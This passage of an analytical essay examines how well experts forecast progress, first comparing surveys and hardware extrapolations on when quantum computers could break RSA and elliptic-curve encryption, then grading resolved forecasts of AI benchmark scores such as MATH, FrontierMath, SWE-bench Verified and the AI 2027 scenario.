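The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated March 2026, has the highest ten-year estimate so far. On average, its 26 respondents put the probability of a CRQC at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15.

Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consulting firm, discusses the results in a commentary also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). Thirteen of the 26 respondents put the ten-year chance at about 50% or higher, compared with ten of 32 the year before. They cited Google's error-correction experiment, progress with neutral atoms and Gidney's 2025 estimate. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University, reviewed the obstacles facing each kind of hardware and concluded that they were mainly engineering problems. He expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

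Ivezic writes that the lower ten-year figure rose from 14% to 28%, but the 2024 figure was about 19%. In the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), 14% is the upper figure for five years. The lower ten-year figure rose by nine percentage points and the upper one by 15.

Some of that rise would have occurred even if nobody had changed their mind, because a ten-year period that starts a year later also ends a year later. The table gives the averages with the years they refer to. The 2023 averages come from the counts in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*.

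| Survey | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4–11% by 2028 | 17–31% by 2033 | 33–54% by 2038 |
| 2024 | 5–14% by 2029 | 19–34% by 2034 | 39–62% by 2039 |
| 2025 | – | 28–49% by 2035 | 51–70% by 2040 |

A straight line between the 2024 panel's averages for 2034 and 2039 gives 23% to 40% for 2035. The 2025 panel gave 28% to 49% for that year, so it was five to nine points more optimistic about the same date, although the ten-year forecast rose by nine to 15 points. The same calculation removes the previous year's increase, since the 2023 answers imply 20% to 35% for 2034 and the 2024 panel gave 19% to 34%.

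### Has the expected date moved since 2019?

Expectations for the mid-2030s fell before they rose. Sevilla and Riedel report that half of the experts in the 2019 survey thought a machine able to break RSA-2048 was likely or highly likely by 2035. In 2024, 16% of the panel thought such a machine was likely or better within ten years, or 31% including those who chose "about 50%". The decline was proportionally steeper for an earlier date. In 2019, 22.7% of the experts thought it likely or highly likely by 2030, but in 2024 one of the 32 respondents thought it likely within five years.

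Ivezic reports that Mosca and Piani acknowledge that estimates for the mid-2030s were higher in the 2019 to 2021 surveys than in later ones. They attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to the pandemic's effects on research and investment, and they don't think it shows a lasting slowdown.

A change in the panel's membership can look like a change of opinion, so Mosca and Piani also track the people who have answered every year. There were 18 of them in 2023 and 14 in 2024. In 2023, the whole panel's forecasts had moved to later calendar dates, but those of the regular respondents had moved less, especially for the more distant dates, so some of the apparent delay was probably due to new members. Several experts, however, said they had become more pessimistic. One expected that the leading type of superconducting qubit would very soon become hard to scale up. Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist and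 long-time panellist, said the field was slightly behind schedule because no one had yet achieved a net benefit from error correction.

By 2024, Mosca and Piani found that experts' estimates for a given calendar year were roughly consistent from one survey to the next, and more so among regular respondents. They take this as a sign that the experts see continuous progress.

One regular respondent had deliberately given roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, knowing that this pushed the forecast date back. If everybody answered that way, the average ten-year probability would never change and the expected date would move back by one year every year, much as the expected date of a treatment to stop cancer spreading did in Japan's surveys. For a forecast to stay at the same date, the ten-year probability has to rise as the date approaches.

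The estimated chance of a CRQC by a fixed year should fall slightly if time passes without one and there is no other news. Suppose that in 2019 an expert gave a 5% chance of a CRQC by 2024 and 20% by 2029. If 2024 ends without one, the chance for 2029 falls to 15/95, or about 16%. If the expert still says 20%, other news must have made a CRQC by 2029 seem more likely.

### Consistency is not accuracy

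Experts can give the same date every year and still be wrong. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next survey. The near-agreement between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was no evidence that either date was right.

Following the same people removes the effect of changes in the panel, but it preserves any error they share. Regular respondents may remember their previous answers, and they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. They could, for example, misjudge for years how hard it will be to connect thousands of chips.

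Outcomes so far can't settle which forecasts are right. The five-year forecasts from the earliest editions have expired without a CRQC, as almost everyone expected, since most panellists have tended to consider one so soon extremely unlikely. In 2015, before the series began, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. If 2026 ends without such a machine, that will be only weak evidence against his estimate. The 2031 forecast is a better test because his even chance is well above the roughly 11% to 22% implied by his panel's 2024 averages.

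Mosca and Piani call their respondents uniquely qualified but add that this doesn't mean any of them can correctly predict what will happen and when. One respondent found the estimate very difficult because so few engineering projects have overcome similarly hard problems. The two also explain that an expert who learns more may become more confident that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer will eventually exist but less inclined to expect it soon.

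Of the things that could prevent a CRQC for 30 years or longer, the panel's respondents in 2024 worried most about ordinary technical difficulty, well ahead of overlooked physical effects such as correlated noise. Some mentioned a loss of funding or interest. One thought recent experiments obliged sceptics to produce much more solid arguments or keep quiet. The panel's confidence is reasonable if every remaining problem is the kind that engineers eventually solve, but many physicists in 1964 thought the same of the remaining problems in fusion.

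### How much depends on who answers?

The *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) included answers from nearly 50 experts. The number fell to 37 in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Ivezic argues that with so few people and such wide bins, two or three respondents changing bins can produce a headline. That overstates the effect if they move only one bin. When three of 26 people go from "unlikely" to "about 50%", the upper average rises by less than five percentage points and the lower one by less than three.

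People who leave the panel can have a larger effect. Suppose the six most sceptical respondents in 2024 had dropped out and the other 26 had given the same answers. The ten-year average would have been 23% to 42% instead of 19% to 34%. Adding four to six points for the extra year would bring it to about 27% to 47%, close to the figures published for 2025. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that the sceptics all left, but it shows that the jump could have occurred without anyone becoming more optimistic. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 answers of people who took part in both years would measure changes in opinion far better than the published averages do.

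The panel has also become less representative. Ivezic counts 12 respondents from Europe, nine from North America, three from Asia and two from Oceania in 2025. None came from China, although the 2024 panel had included Chinese participants. This matters because the survey asks about a machine built anywhere, and the panel thinks China is the country most likely to challenge North America's lead within five years. Ivezic also points out that few respondents come from companies building error-corrected machines or from national laboratories that do secret work.

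The 2025 survey included a question about secret research. Of the 22 experts who answered, most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27% said more than three years. Those guesses help show how uncertain the panel is, but people without access to a secret programme can't know how advanced it is.

### Results that came too late

Several new estimates of the hardware requirement appeared after the 2025 survey ended but before its report reached most readers, including those by Webster and colleagues for RSA-2048 and by Babbush and colleagues for elliptic curves. Ivezic concludes that an annual opinion survey is too slow for such a fast-moving field. evolutionQ itself responded with a note, *Quantum Briefing*, which says that the wait for a CRQC may be getting shorter again because of two new papers. evolutionQ had drawn a similar conclusion from announcements in the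 second quarter of 2025.

How outdated the survey was depends on how far the panel already expected the requirement to fall. Some respondents clearly had such cuts in mind. Elham Kashefi, chief scientist of Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre, wrote in 2024 that better algorithms, better codes and new experiments could together shift the timeline suddenly. But the survey question doesn't separate progress in hardware from cuts in the requirement, so nobody can tell how large a cut the average respondent expected.

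Ivezic would rather track nine technical capabilities and update a score whenever a laboratory publishes a result. He has a stake in this approach because the framework is his own. Such a score would show sooner than a survey how far quantum computers are from being able to break encryption. But a forecast of how fast they will get there would be no more certain with the score than the experts' forecasts are.

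He also objects that Mosca and Piani ask only about RSA-2048. Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much internet traffic and most cryptocurrencies, needs roughly half as many physical qubits to break. If qubit counts double every two years, it could be broken about two years earlier. A company that relies on elliptic curves and plans by the survey may therefore act too late. Mosca and Piani kept the question unchanged to compare answers over time, but they could add a second question and still preserve the series. NESO is developing a tool that gives a separate date for each algorithm and key length.

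The 24-hour limit causes a similar problem. A slower design that needed a month of computing could still make old messages readable, but the survey's question would resolve as no.

### Extrapolating the hardware instead

Sevilla and Riedel based their 2020 forecast on hardware records instead of opinions. They needed a measure that had a value for existing machines, and at the time no machine had a single working logical qubit. They therefore defined the generalized logical qubit, which can be a fraction:

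generalized logical qubits = N / [1 + 4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p)]²

N is the number of physical qubits, p and p_th are again the physical error rate and its threshold of about 1%, and p_L is the logical error rate they accepted, 10⁻¹⁸. If p is 0.1%, the upper logarithm (to base 10) is 15.5 and the lower one is 1. The expression in brackets is then 63, so one generalized logical qubit takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. A machine with 100 such physical qubits has 0.025 generalized logical qubits, and that number would have to double about 17 times to reach their requirement of 4,100.

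They fitted exponential trends to the best qubit numbers and error rates that laboratories reported for superconducting machines, and extended both. This gave less than a 5% chance of reaching 4,100 before 2039. They considered the method optimistic about quantum computing because it assumed continued exponential growth and ignored both the limits on which qubits can interact and the higher error rates of larger machines.

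The 2024 panel's average for 2039 was 39% to 62%. Sevilla and Riedel had called their results more pessimistic than the 2019 survey but "broadly comparable", which is hard to accept when half of those experts thought a machine likely by 2035. But the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. The 5% reflects how far the fitted trend might vary, not the chance that the trend or the requirement is wrong. Sevilla and Riedel warned that a judgement based on all the evidence could give very different odds, and offered their result as a supplement to expert opinion. Mosca and Piani point out that the field is too young to have a long record. The panel can also consider hardware that the model leaves out, such as neutral atoms. The 2024 respondents rated these almost as highly as superconducting qubits for building a machine of about 100 logical qubits within ten years.

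Later cuts in the requirement have badly weakened the 2039 forecast. Gidney's design needs only about a third as many logical qubits, and it protects them with far fewer physical qubits than the index assumes. A million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1% score only 252 on Sevilla and Riedel's index, so the requirement has fallen by a factor of 16, or four doublings. If the score doubled every two years, to take a round number, the date before which the chance was under 5% would move from 2039 to 2031, even with no error in their hardware trend. A hundred thousand physical qubits score about 25, but the score is a poor measure of the design by Webster and colleagues, because the index ignores the links between distant qubits on which that design depends.

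Sevilla and Riedel also gave a less than 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate error-corrected computing on superconducting hardware before 2026. They set the threshold at one generalized logical qubit, or nearly 4,000 good physical qubits. The leading machines have hundreds, so the forecast was right by that definition. But Google's experiment had already produced a logical qubit that outlasted its physical ones. Although the machine stored the qubit without computing with it, many people would have accepted this as the first sign that error correction worked.

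### Other forecasts with a date

In December 2018, the National Academies' *New Cryptography Must Be Developed and Deployed Now* (2018) called a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years highly unlikely. Two years of that forecast remain, and it still looks right. Assessments from 2025 put the machine later than that. *The status of quantum computer development* (2025), by Wilhelm-Mauch, Steinwandt and colleagues, commissioned by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), found that researchers had removed major obstacles in 2024. It conservatively estimated that a code-breaking machine would probably be available within 16 years, according to the announcement circulated by PWG (2025), an industry group for printing standards. Ivezic gives the BSI's estimate as 15 years, or possibly ten if more efficient error-correcting codes succeed.

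The study's leader, Wilhelm-Mauch, has long served on Mosca and Piani's panel, so the study isn't an independent check on the survey. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave a range of 10 to 20 years in June 2025. *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report*, a commentary on the same website as Ivezic's, rejects that range as too late. The industry body ATIS said in *Quantum Technologies and the Cryptographic Threat Timeline* (2025) that expert estimates of a date after 2035 might be too conservative.

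The BSI study came out before Gidney's 2025 estimate, and the GAO report only weeks after it. Forecasts published after estimates fell further in early 2026 predict earlier dates, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. David Shaw (2026), chief analyst at the market-research firm GQI, considers RSA-2048 the wrong benchmark and expects elliptic-curve cryptography to be broken first. Project Eleven (2026), which sells protection against quantum attacks, has published a model with three scenarios.

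| Source | Published | What the machine must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI study | January 2025 | Break widely used encryption | Probably by about 2041 |
| GAO | June 2025 | Break widely used encryption | 2035 to 2045 |
| Mosca and Piani | March 2026 | Break RSA-2048 in 24 hours | 28–49% by about 2035, 51–70% by about 2040 |
| Shaw | April 2026 | Break 256-bit elliptic curves, with no need for speed | Most likely 2032, at worst 2029 |
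| Project Eleven | May 2026 | Break widely used encryption | 2033, with scenarios from 2030 to 2042 |

The 2025 panel's average reaches 50% in about 2035 on the upper reading of the bins and about 2040 on the lower one, three to eight years later than Shaw's date. Breaking elliptic curves takes fewer qubits, which would explain about two of those years if hardware doubles every two years. Shaw also allows slow attacks on stored data, which the survey's 24-hour limit excludes, and he wrote after the publication of the estimates that the panel had missed. The two forecasts could therefore be several years apart even if Shaw and the panel agreed about how fast hardware will improve.

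## Resolved forecasts of AI reasoning

Unlike the quantum panel's answers, many forecasts of AI benchmark scores have already resolved, because they usually look only a year or two ahead. People who cite the outcomes often conclude that experts underestimate AI progress, especially on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. The early results strongly support this conclusion, but some later forecasts were accurate or too high.

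### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group offered prizes for forecasting the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, contains competition problems for which the system must produce the answer itself. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested vision, one with short videos and the other with images altered to fool the system. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to the accuracy of their probabilities. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their first-year forecasts with the results.

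| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to nearly double, but the result was four times their forecast. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt did not claim to have foreseen the results himself. In 2021 he had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do.

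The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought this limit might explain his miss on the MMLU question, but that the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 with no such limit. They had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years.

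The record on MATH came from Google's Minerva model, whose results appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If they had appeared on 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. A single one-year forecast is therefore a poor test of judgement when the record moves in jumps. Samotsvety's forecast is better evidence of a real underestimate, because it was for 2026 and a day's delay in Minerva's results would make no difference to it.

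By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) this time checked his own forecasts too. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did marginally better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH, where the result was within their range, but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt thought someone could beat that just by combining the strengths of two existing models.

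Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, which helps in judging whether his two good forecasts were luck. Most of those sources did contribute, and he judged that several contributed about as much as he had guessed. His main omission was that new models would train on more data as well as being larger.

The 2023 result for MATH also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that set the record described a way of choosing among many attempted answers that added about ten points, but the method relied on training data that the contest didn't allow. Shortly after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether such results should count in future rounds, since many human competitions ban calculators.

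### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), on which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues based *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological threats. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their answers, with rewards for both accuracy and good arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

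| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this less than a 1 in 40 chance, and the experts about 1 in 12. Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more.

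Part of the difference came from how closely each group followed the news. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt concluded that the superforecasters had failed to foresee this result, whereas some experts probably knew of it before they answered. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts but remained below the experts' 2024 median of 80%.

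Steinhardt had expected experts to do worse than general forecasters, because the experts he talked to informally had underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters. He suggested two reasons why the experts did better in the tournament. Experts who agree to make formal forecasts may be better at it than their colleagues, and people think harder about a number they submit for a reward than about one they mention in conversation. He still thought their ranges were too narrow.

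### Why the groups were level overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. For comparison, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but progress was slow. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were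 different people, but both groups expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate.

The other reason is that the four AI questions were a small share of the 38. The institute used its own scoring method, but as an illustration, if the four AI results are treated as yes-or-no events and given Brier scores, where lower is better, the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. The superforecasters could make up that gap by scoring just 0.03 better on each of the other 34 questions.

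How strongly the AI results favour the experts depends on how closely the four questions are related. If they were independent, the experts would have given the combination of all four a probability of about one in 500 and the superforecasters about one in 32,000, so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to one. But the same few families of language models accounted for all four results. If any AI able to win Olympiad gold were certain to reach the other three scores too, the probability of all four would equal the probability of gold, and the ratio would fall to less than four to one. The true ratio is between these figures, and probably closer to the lower one.

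Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, where these methods are hard to beat. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation. On the MATH benchmark, however, assuming no change would have produced a very large error. A tournament's overall ranking therefore depends on its mix of questions, and results on the AI questions, though there are few of them, are a better guide to whose AI forecasts to trust.

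### The LEAP panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and is due to survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. In late 2025, panellists forecast the best score AI models would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on the first attempt and none of the hard ones.

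The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was nearly five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had expected at least 60% by 2030.

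This miss is weaker evidence than the one on MATH, though it looks as bad, because the test was tiny. One reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving two. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that AI had solved. A model able to solve 20% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six.

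The question also counts the best score by any model on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so the answer can no longer fall below 33%, even if every later model does worse on later sets. A lucky result can raise the record permanently, so a forecaster should expect the record to be higher than the typical ability of the best models. The panellists could have allowed for that, but their error is still weaker evidence about how fast programming ability is improving than a gap of nearly five years suggests.

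In a later round, in April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. The best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the experts expected a little over one doubling in eight months, or about one every seven months. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached more than six hours by the end of the year. In May, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. At the recent pace, growth from there to the experts' forecast would take about two weeks.

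Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the horizon doubled every four months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the outcome is not yet known. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament.

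### A survey about 2025

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey for 2025 did better. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Most said that they had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years of it, so they were closer to well-informed enthusiasts than to a panel of leading researchers. Epoch AI gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 beside the results:

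| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

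The forecasters were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst miss was on Cybench. Some who explained their forecasts had thought the exercises looked hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. A wrong guess about what companies will publish can make a forecast wrong even if the forecaster is right about AI ability.

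The best known scores rose during the survey, when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The model raised the top score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and to about 24% on FrontierMath. For FrontierMath, the median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was well below the eventual score, while the median among those who answered afterwards was somewhat too high. The overall median of 40% was therefore nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

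Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did contain it, though the coverage was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench. The average is limited evidence of good calibration, because hundreds of people were forecasting the same five related outcomes. If all the respondents had given identical ranges, the coverage on each benchmark would have been either 0% or 100%.

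### What mathematicians expected of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of its hardest problems, expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Within about a month, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, although o3's highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%.

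Those scores did not prove Tao wrong. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system could score 25% without solving any problems of the kind he had commented on. Models could also sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without being able to prove it.

Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best score at its release in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. Tao's remark, made less than two years earlier, was too cautious, though nobody can score it as a forecast because he attached no probability to it.

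People who knew the benchmark well also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress. In May 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he thought 75% was a reasonable forecast because models seemed close to solving most of the graduate-level problems. The best score was 40.7%, and he concluded that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump and had trusted difficulty levels that were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve.

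The accurate forecast of 40% was for a score on a test with many faulty problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported corrections to 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Because of those errors, even a forecaster who knew exactly how good the models would be at mathematics could have missed the 2025 score.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo was its lead author and Lifland a coauthor. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. It is therefore fair to test the scenario's general speed, even though each specific event in it was unlikely.

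In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 0.65. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

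The 65% figure depends on how they weighted the predictions. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative about AI progress than measures of ability. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. Their reason for grouping the predictions is sensible, but they chose the weights after seeing the results.

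In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, so models made about a fifth of the expected gain. The survey respondents' forecast of 88% was also too high. Epoch AI was puzzled by the shortfall, because earlier analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 may explain it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, which is below both forecasts. Both forecasts may therefore have been more accurate about programming ability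 than about benchmark scores.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Progress in 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's forecasting model. But the graph that the project originally published, which readers saw in 2025, contained an error and showed a faster rise. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed.

The scenario slightly underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would make $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted that company valuations would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but this happened in October. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up the work of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project says most of this error was in the starting estimate, because METR had not yet published a trial that found AI slowed software developers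 down. The forecasters' revised estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. These predictions are harder to check, and the two were grading their own work. They concede that some of the predictions were easy. They also report clear misses. For example, they had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now think the lead is at most two months.

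The end of 2026 will provide a sharper test. In a central run at the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by then. The LEAP experts' median for the same quantity is about 35 times lower. The horizon would have to double every six weeks from the May measurement to reach 120 hours by December. During 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo came to expect slower progress, but by August 2026 the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had moved its dates slightly earlier again.

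### Do experts underestimate AI reasoning?

Broad panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, with forecasts that were too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro. People who followed AI closely enough to answer a specialist newsletter's survey were about right on average, and *AI 2027*'s forecasts were too high on several measures. Because the people who sign up to forecast differ so much, the finding that experts underestimate AI partly reflects who was asked.

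In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice of benchmarks also makes underestimates look worse than they are. Organisers prefer tests on which current systems do badly, since a test that systems have nearly mastered leaves little to forecast. The best score can't fall, so someone who forecasts 12.7% when it is 6.9% can be too high by at most six points but too low by as many as 87. On such tests, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's large errors would mostly be underestimates. Near the top of the scale, the 100% ceiling limits underestimates instead, and the clearest overestimates were on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already about 72%. Counting how often results exceeded the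 median forecast is therefore fairer than measuring by how much. By that count the broad panels still underestimated AI, although on only a handful of related questions.

A low score on a new benchmark may also mean only that few people have tried to improve it. One reader of Steinhardt's first report noted that hardly any models had been tested on MATH when the forecasters answered. He compared MATH to LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Forecasters could have used such cases as a base rate.

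Scores can also rise without better reasoning if models have seen the problems in training. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this contamination across widely used benchmarks, and OpenAI found it in an audit of SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who correctly predicted a model's reasoning ability would then predict too low a score. Contamination can't explain the Olympiad result, though, because the contest sets new problems every year. Both groups in the tournament had also thought that outcome the least likely, so it is the best single piece of evidence that they underestimated reasoning itself.

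Tests may also change between the forecast and the result. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast of 60% and the 72.6% a model achieved refer to somewhat different tests. The final figure for RE-Bench comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. It is not clear whether either change raised or lowered the scores, but each makes it harder to treat a ten-point gap as a forecasting error.

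The record is more mixed outside reasoning. Steinhardt's forecasters expected too much progress in classifying altered images, and the tournament's participants expected far too much in climate technology. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated language models in particular, rather than technology in general. These models' abilities improved together as companies made them larger and trained them on more data.

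### From scores to practical results

Respondents to the 2025 survey were roughly right about benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion. They were also too low on biological and chemical risk, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating to "high", which it did. These results don't fit the idea that benchmarks improved quickly but were poor guides to practical capability, because forecasts should then have been too low on scores and too high on everything else.

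Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Forecasts of practical effects were therefore too high in some cases and too low in others. Forecasters had less data on these effects than on benchmarks, and revenue, risk ratings and public opinion depend on the decisions of companies and voters as well as on what AI can do.

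Some practical milestones are hard to judge even afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after news that AI had proved many theorems, she decided that her prediction had failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Her forecast for the 50% time horizon was easier to judge, and by early March it was clearly too low.

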